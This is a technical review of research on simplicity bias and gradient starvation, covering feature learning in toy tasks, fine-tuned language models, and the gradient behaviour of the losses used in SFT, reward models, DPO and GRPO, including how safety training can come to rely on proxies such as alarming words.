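In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a network to predict an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard one was parity, meaning whether an odd number of four other bits were on. The network eventually got both right on every test example.

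The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature accounted for. The easy feature accounted for far more, and its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature. The plot showed almost no trace of the hard feature, parity, so on its own it could hide the fact that the network was able to compute it.

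One feature dominates here, but the other is still present. Chen and colleagues' plots of harmful and harmless prompts call for the same caution, because a plot can miss a feature that accounts for little of the variation. A decoder can still pick up such a feature, so the failed decoders in Hermann and Lampinen's XOR task are stronger evidence of absence than an overlapping plot would be.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the small signal affected the network's answers. Shifting the activations along the direction of the hard feature, parity, flipped the network's answers about parity without changing its answers about the easy feature, unless the shift was extremely large. Shifting them along the easy feature's direction did the reverse. Flipping the parity answers took a much smaller shift than flipping the easy feature's answers, as expected if parity accounts for less of the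 variation.

Each feature had its own output and its own loss, so learning one couldn't use up the gradient for the other, but the easy feature still dominated. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Part of the remaining gap seems to arise because a network can compute parity in many ways. The gap disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first and the researchers counted every pattern of the relevant bits.

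The easy feature doesn't always dominate. ResNets that classified colour, texture and shape at once represented shape most strongly, although shape was the slowest to learn. The preference switched to colour and texture in another task with three objects per picture. So the ranking depends on architecture and task as well as difficulty.

### How more data changes the winner

If a complex feature predicts better than a simple one, a large enough dataset should eventually favour it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this precise by treating learning as compression. Suppose someone wants to send the labels of a dataset in as few bits as possible to a person who already has the inputs. They can send a predictive model first, and then the corrections it needs. Leaving out the randomness that no model can predict, the total cost is

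L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label because the model predicts imperfectly. A simple feature has a small L and a complex one has a large L, which pays off only if its D is smaller. The complex feature becomes the better choice when

N > (L_complex − L_simple)/(D_simple − D_complex)

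For instance, if the complex feature costs 1,000 bits more to describe and saves 0.4 bits per example, the switch comes at 2,500 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify handwritten digits as low or high, with colour as an unreliable proxy, much like the task Pezeshki and colleagues had used. To estimate L for a feature, they trained networks on that feature alone and added up the extra loss before the networks learned it. They then predicted the dataset size at which networks would switch features. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across all their experiments, though real networks shifted gradually, whereas the theory predicts a jump.

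This is impressive, but the account does not explain why some features are more available than others, because L in effect measures how many examples the network needs to learn a feature. The account instead describes how much additional predictivity makes up for lower availability. Each candidate model also uses a separate set of features, whereas real features overlap and interact.

The formula agrees with Shah and colleagues' main result. If the simple feature is always right, the complex one saves no bits per example, so no amount of similar data will produce a switch. The noisy version is a harder test because the linear feature left a tenth of the examples completely unpredictable. This adds an average of 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits across the 40,000 examples. The compression account fits the networks' preference for the linear feature only if a seven-band feature takes over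 4,000 bits more to learn. That is possible, but neither group measured the difference.

More data of the same kind can also make a network less robust, if it leads the network to rely on a cue that is unreliable outside the training set. In another experiment, Marty and colleagues added small watermarks to the images. The watermarks helped predict the label, but a network had to memorise many of them to benefit. Networks relied on the digits most at intermediate dataset sizes, then shifted to the watermarks as the dataset grew.

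Extra data can slow a transformer's learning, so a test of the compression account needs to allow longer training as the dataset grows. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers and ordinary multilayer networks on parity features, where the network must discover which half of a string of bits counts. Longer strings make a feature less available. On a single 18-bit feature with no noise, a transformer given 10,000 training steps reached 75.7% accuracy on new data after training on 8,000 examples, but only 50.1% with 80,000. The model trained on 80,000 examples hadn't overfitted, since its accuracy on the training data was also near 50%. With 100,000 steps, it reached 100%.

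With enough of both, the preference for the easier feature largely went away. In Paren's tests with two features, one had 8 bits and was right 85% of the time, while the other had 6 to 12 bits and varied in reliability. With 80,000 or more examples, both kinds of network used the more predictive feature in every case. The models were much smaller than any current language model, and the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the networks they were compared with, so the experiments are stronger evidence of each architecture's tendencies than of which architecture is better.

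### Is it starvation?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features over complex ones, and gradient starvation is one possible cause. Removing the simple feature shows that it was crowding out the complex one, but any other kind of competition between them would give the same result. To identify starvation, researchers need to know whether the loss was already low while the complex feature was not growing.

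Shah and colleagues' theorem provides such a case. It concerns a network with one hidden layer, trained with hinge loss on a linear feature, a three-band slab feature and noise. Hinge loss gives each example a full-strength gradient until the network classifies it with a margin of 1, and no gradient after that. Every example stays below that margin throughout the proof, so the slab isn't starved of gradient. The weights on the linear feature grow steadily, but those on the slab barely change. This is because the slab's value is +1 for half the positive examples and −1 for the other half, so the gradients on its weights nearly cancel out. The proof ends just as the linear feature is about to give every example its full margin, at which point the gradient stops. Saturation could then keep the network from ever learning the slab, but it doesn't explain why the network learned the linear feature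 so much faster.

The solution that training converges to may also ignore the complex feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) studies extremely wide networks with one hidden layer and cross-entropy loss. It proves that, under certain technical conditions, if training converges, it reaches a max-margin solution that uses only the linear feature, however many complex features are available. This is because using a complex feature would take more weight to achieve the same margin. In this setting, even unlimited training wouldn't make the network use the complex features. The paper also proves that a second network would use them if it were trained on data without the linear feature.

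Paren's transformers are a different kind of counterexample. Their training data had five easy features that were each right 60% of the time and a harder one that was always right. A majority vote of the easy features is right only about 68% of the time, so the easy features alone can't bring the loss close to zero. With 8,000 examples, both the transformers and the multilayer networks got about 99.9% of the training data right, but they mostly failed to use the reliable feature once it had 10 or more bits, and they did badly on new data. Memorisation may have starved the reliable feature of gradient, although Paren attributes the failure to too little data. When training used fresh examples at every step, which made memorisation impossible, the multilayer networks improved, as expected if memorisation had been the obstacle. The transformers often did worse, and in the hardest cases they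 failed to learn the reliable feature while the loss was still high, whereas starvation happens when other features have already brought the loss down.

The best evidence for starvation would come from keeping the simple feature in the data while preventing the gradient from fading, as Pezeshki and colleagues did in the two-moons problem. None of the experiments on slabs or parity tried this. Shah and colleagues ran a related test by reversing the order of learning, training a network first on seven-band slab features and then on data that also had a linear feature. If a low loss starves whatever comes later, the network should have kept using the slabs and ignored the linear feature, but if networks simply prefer simple features, it should have dropped the slabs. It used both. They suggest that it picked up the linear feature because its loss hadn't quite reached zero when the second stage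 began. When they raised the loss by mixing the network's weights at the start of that stage half and half with random ones, it used only the linear feature.

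## Does pretraining protect a model when it is fine-tuned?

The networks in the slab and parity experiments started from random weights, so they had to learn a feature before they could use it. A pretrained model already has many features when fine-tuning starts. If the network in the chess example had learned to play from other books before it received the one with red arrows, the arrows could not have stopped it from learning chess, but it could still have come to rely on them to choose its moves.

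A pretrained network can represent a feature without using it to produce its output. To turn such a network into a classifier, researchers usually replace its last layer with a new, untrained one. Neither the proxy nor the intended feature then has a learned connection to the output, and pretraining helps only by making the intended feature more available. A chat model keeps its output layer during fine-tuning, so it may already act on the intended feature to some degree.

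The logistic regression example gives an idea of how much such a head start helps. As before, the proxy has a strength of 3, the intended feature has a strength of 1, and training stops at 99% confidence. This time the proxy's weight starts at zero, but the intended feature's weight may start higher.

| Starting weight on the intended feature | Confidence before fine-tuning | Probability of the right label when the features conflict, after fine-tuning |
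|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 88% | 48% |
| 4 | 98% | 97% |

The proxy's weight still grows three times as fast, but a classifier that starts closer to 99% confidence reaches it before that weight has grown much. Starvation now helps the trainer, because the intended feature was learned first and leaves little gradient for the proxy. This protection fades with very long training. In the bottom row, the proxy would catch up with the intended feature once the classifier reached about 99.99% confidence.

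### Extractability and evidence

Researchers noticed early on that pretrained language models often did not use features they appeared to have. After fine-tuning on a standard inference dataset, BERT, a 2018 language model, classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". The two sentences share all their words, and in 90% of training pairs with this kind of overlap, the first sentence did imply the second. Yet decoders could identify who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

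In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Lovering, Jha and colleagues proposed that two quantities decide which feature a fine-tuned model uses. The first, extractability, is essentially availability in a pretrained model. They measured it in bits, much as Marty and colleagues later did, and a feature takes few bits if a classifier built on the model learns it quickly. The second, evidence, is the share of training examples in which the proxy appears without the intended feature.

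The researchers built 20 pairs of features from English grammar. In one pair, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the proxy was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. Each model trained on 2,000 sentences that had both features or neither, plus a varying share of proxy-only sentences. They recorded the smallest share at which the model performed almost perfectly. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the proxy, the smaller the share of proxy-only sentences the model needed. The correlation was −0.82 for the language model BERT and −0.67 for the language model T5.

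When the intended feature was easier to extract than the proxy, models used it even without any proxy-only sentences. The data then fitted both features equally well, so the preference for the intended one came from pretraining. When the intended feature was much harder to extract, the models needed many proxy-only sentences. Lovering and colleagues write that "one feature may hide the other", and BERT and T5 did both learn every intended feature with over 99% accuracy when tested on it in isolation.

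This is decent evidence of crowding out, but it doesn't show that gradient starvation caused it, because the researchers didn't track the gradient. They also note that they hadn't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. To show that, they would have had to change a feature's extractability before fine-tuning and see whether this changed which feature the model used.

Examples that contain the proxy without the intended feature teach a model that the proxy isn't enough, but the model can still fit them by learning that both features must be present. In a preliminary experiment with sequences of numbers, small networks learned to recognise the intended feature alongside the proxy but failed when the intended feature appeared alone. By the same logic, harmless prompts with alarming words can teach a model not to refuse because of the words alone, without teaching it to refuse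 a harmful request in mild language.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 with rewards (*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, 2023). In one task, GPT-2 had to write positive text if the prompt contained a rating above 6 out of 10, and the proxy was the word "review" before the rating. GPT-2 stopped following the proxy only when at least 5% of prompts contained the proxy without the intended feature. A task with a much harder intended feature required 50%, and GPT-2 seems to have learned to write negative text there whatever the prompt. The researchers excluded runs that failed to learn a reasonable policy, so the results describe only training that broadly worked.

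A model can also represent a feature without favouring it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) first checked that versions of the language model RoBERTa could learn a grammatical feature. They then fine-tuned the models on data that fitted both that feature and a surface one, such as "the" coming before "a". The models needed far more pretraining data to prefer the grammatical feature than to represent it.

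Such preferences can appear without fine-tuning. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) put ambiguous examples in the prompts of two GPT-3 models. On two text-comparison tasks, the base model tended to follow shallow cues such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned model tended to follow meaning. Neither model's weights changed during the test, so a gradient that faded as the model learned the examples can't explain the choice between features. The instruction-tuned model may have seen similar tasks in its earlier training, which would make its better choices less surprising.

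### Refitting only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that retraining only the last layer after fine-tuning greatly reduced the network's reliance on a proxy. They fine-tuned a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one fitted on a small balanced dataset in which the proxy no longer predicted the label, leaving the other layers unchanged. If the proxy had kept the network from learning the intended feature, this shouldn't have helped much, because the new layer would not have had that feature to use.

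They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the combination of label and proxy where it does worst. In the bird task, for example, that group might be waterbirds photographed on land.

| Task | Proxy | Worst-group accuracy before | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird or waterbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences relate | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
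| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of groups such as women or Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 4.9 percentage points, as one would expect when a classifier gives up a cue that usually works.

In a more extreme version of the bird task, every training image showed a landbird on land or a waterbird on water, so the training set had no counterexamples to the proxy. The fine-tuned network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when either kind of bird could appear on either background. On a plain grey background it was 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network fine-tuned only on grey-background images. The proxy dominated the network's predictions, but learning it reduced accuracy on the birds alone by only about 1.5 points.

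These results count against a strong reading of gradient starvation, in which a sufficient proxy prevents the network from ever having a usable version of the intended feature. They are compatible with a weaker reading, in which the fading gradient leaves that feature with too small a weight in the last layer. This could happen because, once the earlier layers are fixed, the last layer is a logistic regression on their features. Refitting the last layer on balanced data can't show whether it did, because balanced data also remove the reason to rely on the proxy.

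The bird network had already been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a last layer to a pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on the bird task. It reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 92.9% when they fine-tuned the whole network first. A larger model pretrained on more images reached 94% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. So most of what refitting recovers in the bird task was in the network before fine-tuning exposed it to the proxy. Fine-tuning didn't destroy it, but the result provides little evidence about whether a network can learn a new feature while a proxy is available.

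Izmailov and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved the intended features for hair colour, satellite images and chest X-rays in every model they tested, despite the proxies in the data. The satellite and X-ray images don't look much like ImageNet photographs, so the networks had more to learn. Networks without pretraining did poorly on the bird and satellite images, even with a refitted last layer.

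They also compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On the birds, group DRO reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After refitting, the scores were 90% and 91.1% respectively. Group DRO had mostly improved how the last layer weighted the features, and had hardly improved the features themselves.

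Pretraining isn't always necessary for the intended feature to survive. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half, similar to those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit always predicted the label, the networks misclassified every mismatched image in the worst group. Decoders could still recover the bottom half well when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. They did much worse when it showed a car or truck, unless at least 1% of the training images broke the correlation. So the strong reading holds up best when a very simple proxy is always right, the intended feature is much more complex and the network has no pretraining. Safety fine-tuning may meet the first two conditions, but it always starts from a pretrained network.

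The evidence for language is weaker. Both text tasks used BERT, and when the task was to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic, refitting still left about 30% of the worst group misclassified. Those errors could come from damage by the proxy, but also from noisy labels or from features that BERT never had.

### Damage outside the last layer

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) found that proxy reliance isn't confined to the last layer. They trained pairs of image classifiers in parallel, one on clean data and one on skewed data in which a proxy nearly always matched the label. The two networks shared some of their layers, so they could combine, for example, early layers trained on clean images with a last layer trained on skewed ones. They then tested each combination on clean images.

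The shares of the damage they report for a pretrained ResNet-18 on the bird task work out roughly as follows:

| Earlier layers trained on | Last layer trained on | Error on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| clean data | clean data | 2.1% |
| clean data | skewed data | 2.2% |
| skewed data | clean data | 7.4% |
| skewed data | skewed data | 18.2% |

A clean last layer removes about two-thirds of the extra error. Across the architectures and datasets with the strongest skew, it removed 67% to 88%. This agrees with the refitting studies. The remaining error comes from earlier layers, which supply a somewhat worse version of the intended feature, so the proxy did some damage to the representation even in a pretrained network.

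Clean earlier layers remove almost all the extra error, even when the last layer is trained on skewed data. Apparently the last layer relies heavily on the background only when the earlier layers have learned to make it easy to use. The effect was weaker on hair colour, where up to 17.5% of the extra error remained. Since either repair works fairly well by itself, it makes little sense to attribute the error to one layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that early and middle layers mainly encode the proxy while the last layers mainly lose the intended feature, and that the exact pattern depends on the dataset and architecture.

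The comparison is causal because the networks differed only in the data their layers were trained on. It shows that the proxy harmed the intended feature, but not that a fading gradient caused the harm. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and the damage might be distributed differently in a language model that writes whole answers.

### Language models with planted proxies

Experiments on newer language models have mostly measured behaviour. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh and colleagues (2025) planted proxies in training data for maths problems, constrained instructions and questions about a document. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. The proxy affected either 10% or 90% of the examples.

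Some of the proxies were irrelevant details that appeared only in correct answers, such as a date in the answer to a question that didn't ask for one. Others came from narrowing the data, for example by including only maths problems whose answers lay between 1 and 5. Raising the proxy rate from 10% to 90% often reduced performance. No method was best in every case. DPO and KTO held up relatively well on maths, while supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks with a lot of context, such as questions about documents.

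These drops are hard to interpret as crowding out. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the whole answer, so even a model that understood the document perfectly would learn to add the date. Starvation is also an unlikely explanation for the narrow maths results, because guessing among five equally common numbers is right only a fifth of the time, which leaves plenty of loss to drive learning of the actual maths. Shuieh and colleagues also don't report the models' scores before fine-tuning, so a low score could mean that fine-tuning damaged an existing skill or that it failed to add a new one.

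*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) provides a simpler case. It fine-tunes a language model on 4,038 restaurant reviews, filtered so that every positive review mentions "ambiance" and no negative one does. The model learned to predict positive sentiment when the word appeared. Sentiment is one of the easier things for a language model to recognise, and both GPT-3 models that Si and colleagues tested preferred it to cues such as the word "food". So pretraining a model to recognise the intended feature easily doesn't guarantee protection when the data contain no counterexamples and the proxy is a single word.

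A model that fails on reworded prompts may have memorised its training data rather than learned a general proxy. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) tries to separate these possibilities. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on synthetic data in which a prompt's grammatical pattern was correlated with its subject area. They then varied the prompts to test whether a model had learned the task, memorised particular entities or exact wordings, or linked certain words or grammatical patterns to a subject. The models learned the link between grammar and subject, and it could override a prompt's meaning.

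Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* that pretraining could even make matters worse. They argue that a pretrained model can already write code, so further coding examples produce only moderate gradients. If every example also seems to come from someone hiding malicious intent, that feature is unexpected given the model's pretraining and produces a large gradient. Fine-tuning would then teach the unintended feature fastest because pretraining had already covered the task. They assume this in their theorem and did not measure it directly, but they found that a single direction dominated the weight changes in their experiments, as the assumption would predict.

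Their remedy is also a rough test of crowding out. They fine-tune a model once to find the dominant direction, discard that model, and fine-tune again while removing the direction from the gradient. If the unintended feature had been starving the task, blocking it should improve task performance. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained to write insecure code, kept 98% of its task performance but didn't improve. When a model was trained on financial advice from politically slanted posts, its advice improved and its political drift fell by more than half. The insecure-code result isn't conclusive, because removing the direction may also have removed some of the task's gradient and hidden a small gain. Both experiments also concern broad traits, such as a political leaning, that accompany the task rather than compete with it to predict a label.

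### Easy tokens and hard tokens

The term "gradient starvation" has also entered discussions of supervised fine-tuning with a somewhat different meaning. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, a position paper, divide the tokens in training answers into easy ones, such as common phrases and punctuation, and hard ones on which the reasoning depends. Fine-tuning normally counts every token equally. Since easy tokens are far more common, Shen and colleagues argue, they use up the "optimization budget" before the model can learn the hard ones. They write this as

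E[‖∇L‖ | easy token] ≫ E[‖∇L‖ | hard token]

meaning that the average gradient from an easy token is much larger than from a hard one. They propose giving hard tokens more weight.

They don't measure these gradients, and the inequality is doubtful as written. The gradient on the right token's logit has size 1 − p, the same factor as in the worked example. It is 0.01 for an easy token that the model gives a probability of 99%, and 0.8 for a hard token at 20%, so 80 such easy tokens would match one hard one. Easy tokens could dominate early in training from scratch, when the model can't yet predict them. But a pretrained model has already learned most punctuation and common phrases, so the argument should apply least to fine-tuning.

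The mechanism differs as well. In the chess example, the arrow and the position predict the same move, so learning the arrow removes the error that would have taught the network chess. Easy and hard tokens are separate predictions with separate losses, so learning to predict a comma doesn't reduce the loss on a key step in a calculation two words later. It is reasonable to worry that easy tokens might still interfere with hard ones through shared weights, or make up so much of a batch that the hard ones have little influence on each update, but these problems are different from gradient starvation.

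Shen and colleagues cite methods that drop or down-weight some tokens, with better reported results. These gains suggest that some tokens are more useful for training than others, but they could equally come from removing noise or from reducing imitation of the training answers' style. The paper's use of "starvation" is an analogy without evidence that learning the easy tokens shrinks the gradient on the hard ones while the model still gets them wrong. Getting that evidence would require measuring the gradient on the hard tokens during fine-tuning, with and without the easy tokens in the loss.

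## Do the losses used in RLHF and safety training run out of gradient?

Gradient starvation requires a loss that saturates, meaning it gives almost no gradient on examples the model already handles well. Cross-entropy saturates in the logistic regression example. The other losses used to fine-tune language models also saturate, but under different conditions, some of which are unrelated to proxies.

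### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning adds up the cross-entropy loss over every token of the training answer:

loss = −Σ log p(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

The gradient again scales with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the right token, so each token's gradient shrinks separately as the model learns to predict that token. The total rarely gets close to zero, because most sentences could continue in several acceptable ways. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to reason and answer in Cantonese. The validation losses levelled off at about 0.75 and 0.69, which corresponds to a typical probability of around 50% for the right token.

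The openings of refusals are much more predictable. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2025) reports that 96.1% of Llama 2 7B Chat's answers to a set of harmful requests began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Once a model gives such an opening a probability of 99%, the tokens that determine whether it refuses produce hardly any gradient. The rest of the answer still produces plenty, but most of that concerns wording, so a training loss that stays well above zero doesn't rule out starvation. If alarming words alone make the model confident in "I cannot", it will learn little more about harm from that example.

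### Reward models

A reward model learns from pairs of answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. If r_w is the score of the chosen answer and r_l the score of the rejected one, then

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same function that turned logits into probabilities in logistic regression. The difference r_w − r_l is the reward margin, and the gradient is proportional to σ(−margin). This factor is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and 0.01 when the margin reaches 4.6.

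Suppose the reward model's last layer is linear and the layers below it stay fixed. The score is then a weighted sum of features, and each training step changes the weights by an amount proportional to

σ(−margin) × (features of the chosen answer − features of the rejected answer)

This is logistic regression on the differences between the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer always scores 3 higher on a proxy, such as an apologetic tone, and 1 higher on the intended feature, the proxy supplies 90% of the margin, as in the worked example.

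Working with differences changes which proxies are possible. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so in this linear model any feature of the prompt alone cancels out. An alarming word in the prompt can only matter through a feature that combines it with the answer, such as "the prompt contains this word and the answer is a refusal".

Disagreement between annotators also limits saturation. If a quarter of them prefer the answer the majority rejects, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, or about 1.1. There, the gradient factor is 0.25 on pairs that follow the majority and 0.75 on the rest. The two groups' gradients cancel, so the proxy's weight stops growing, but the gradients on individual pairs are still large. Another feature that helped predict who disagrees would therefore keep receiving gradient. A reward model is most likely to run out of gradient when an easy feature separates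 nearly all the pairs.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO applies the same loss to the language model itself. In place of a reward model's score, it uses an implicit reward:

r = β log(π(answer)/π_ref(answer))

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole answer, π_ref is the probability from the starting model, and β is a constant. The loss is again −log σ(r_w − r_l), and its gradient is

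−β σ(−(r_w − r_l)) × (∇ log π_w − ∇ log π_l)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The two models are identical at the start, so the margin is 0 and the sigmoid factor is 0.5.

With β = 0.1, a margin of 4.6 requires the log-probabilities of the two answers to move apart by 46. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a small change per token is enough. If both answers have 200 tokens, the model can reach this margin by making each token of the chosen answer about 12% more likely and each token of the rejected answer about 11% less likely. It could do this by learning a consistent difference in tone or format, without any improvement in content.

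Cheng and colleagues recorded a DPO run that saturated in this way. A quarter of the examples in the smaller model's supervised fine-tuning data had no reasoning before the answer, and after training on this data the model skipped its reasoning in 64.5% of its outputs. To restore the reasoning, they trained each model with DPO on pairs of its own answers. In 88.1% of the smaller model's pairs, the two answers could be told apart by whether they included reasoning. Its accuracy at ranking unseen pairs reached 98.5% after 14% of the run and rose only 0.7 points over the rest. The gradient repeatedly fell to nearly zero, and was logged as exactly zero at some steps.

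In the larger model's data, only 1.3% of pairs differed in this way. The model's accuracy settled at 92.6%, and its gradient stayed large throughout. The average margin was large for this model too, so most of the gradient probably came from the minority of pairs that it still ranked wrongly or ranked correctly by only a small margin.

An easy feature clearly can make a preference loss run out of gradient early. But the easy feature here was reasoning, which the developers wanted to teach, so it wasn't a proxy. The two models also differed in architecture, size and batch size. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether the smaller model would have learned something harder if its pairs had been less easy to tell apart.

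The DPO runs did have a side effect involving a proxy, answer length. The selection rules required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. On a benchmark that asked for only the letter of the right option, the share of compliant answers fell from 70% before DPO to 10% after. Starvation isn't needed to explain this, because the preference data directly favoured length.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

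A saturated DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer has become more probable. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace this to an effect they call gradient entanglement. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. After one small training step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

chosen: C × (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

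rejected: C × (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

where C is the step size times β times the sigmoid factor. The dot product g_w·g_l measures how far a change that makes one answer more likely does the same for the other.

If ‖g_w‖² = 4, ‖g_l‖² = 9 and g_w·g_l = 5, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −C and the rejected answer's by −4C. The margin grows, so the loss falls as intended, but both answers become less likely. If instead ‖g_w‖² = 9 and ‖g_l‖² = 4, both become more likely. Training makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely only when the dot product is smaller than both squared lengths.

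The dot product tends to be large when the answers share many tokens. Yuan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to label the sentiment of short messages, with the right label as the chosen answer and the wrong one as the rejected answer. The chosen answer became more likely when the answers were single words, but less likely when both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement". A longer shared ending made the drop larger. On a dataset of summaries, DPO usually lowered the probabilities of both answers in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

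In safety training, a harmful answer can therefore become more likely, as long as the refusal paired with it gains even more. This entanglement happens because the loss rewards only the gap between the answers. It doesn't require a weak gradient and can happen from the first step. Saturation can then make the result permanent, because C shrinks as the gap widens. Both probabilities may stay roughly where they are, even if the chosen answer is now less likely than it was before training.

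*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weight of each token in the rejected answer according to whether penalising it would interfere with learning the chosen answer. This raised average scores by 0.97 points over standard DPO across 11 benchmarks of maths, reasoning, coding and question answering. The gain suggests that the interference makes training less effective, at least for capabilities.

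### Groups of answers with the same reward

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, each answer receives a reward, and the method calculates an advantage for answer i:

A_i = (r_i − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. GRPO adds the usual RLHF penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

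Suppose the model writes 8 answers to a harmful prompt and gets a reward of 1 for each refusal and 0 for each answer that complies. If it refuses with probability p, the chance that all 8 rewards are the same is p^8 + (1 − p)^8.

| Chance of refusing | Groups with identical rewards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the reward provides no gradient. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the drift penalty remains, and that penalty just pulls the model back towards the reference model.

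The rare mixed groups partly make up for this. If seven answers refuse and one complies, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The single failure gets an advantage of about −2.6 and each success gets about 0.4, whereas in an evenly split group every advantage is +1 or −1. Lambert also notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers. The compensation is modest. Measured by the total size of the advantages, a prompt with a 99% success rate supplies on average about 1/18 as much signal as one with a 50% success rate, compared with about 1/25 without the division. Larger groups help more. With the 64 answers per prompt that *DeepSeekMath* used, about 53% of groups would have identical rewards at a 99% success rate.

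Other reinforcement learning methods have the same problem. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the model's answers to it get nearly the same reward. The result also covers proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that developers often used for RLHF. Optimisers that rescale the gradient don't solve the problem, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, so the prompt's share remains negligible.

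Exact ties are rare when the rewards come from a reward model, but eight good refusals might all score between 0.98 and 0.99. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation of these scores makes the advantages about as large as if the scores had ranged from 0 to 1. Training could then produce a strong gradient towards a proxy, such as whatever length or phrasing the reward model happened to score slightly higher.

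GRPO also differs from the other losses on examples that the model confidently gets wrong.

| Loss | Factor in the gradient | Nearly always right | Nearly always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 − p | close to 0 | close to 1 |
| Reward model | σ(−margin) | close to 0 | close to 1 |
| DPO | β σ(−margin) | close to 0 | close to β |
| GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards | advantage | usually 0 | usually 0 |

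This could matter a great deal for a model that relies on a proxy, because the model may learn very little from counterexamples in the training set that would correct the proxy. A harmful request in mild language, for example, is a counterexample to the rule "refuse alarming words". If the model complies with this request 99% of the time, the opening of a refusal would produce close to the largest possible gradient in supervised fine-tuning. In GRPO, however, all eight responses would fail and receive the same reward in 92% of groups, so those groups would provide no reward gradient.

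*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this focus on prompts of intermediate difficulty as a natural curriculum. The description fits if the model gradually gets better at hard prompts. But if a proxy makes the model almost certain to refuse some prompts and almost certain to comply with others, few prompts of intermediate difficulty may remain.

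Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured how often all the answers in a group received the same reward while training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems. With four answers per group, 69% of the 800 groups they logged were all right or all wrong, mostly all wrong, and GRPO raised accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%. With eight answers per group, accuracy reached 81.7%. With groups of four, it reached 73.8% when each right answer was given an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in its group.

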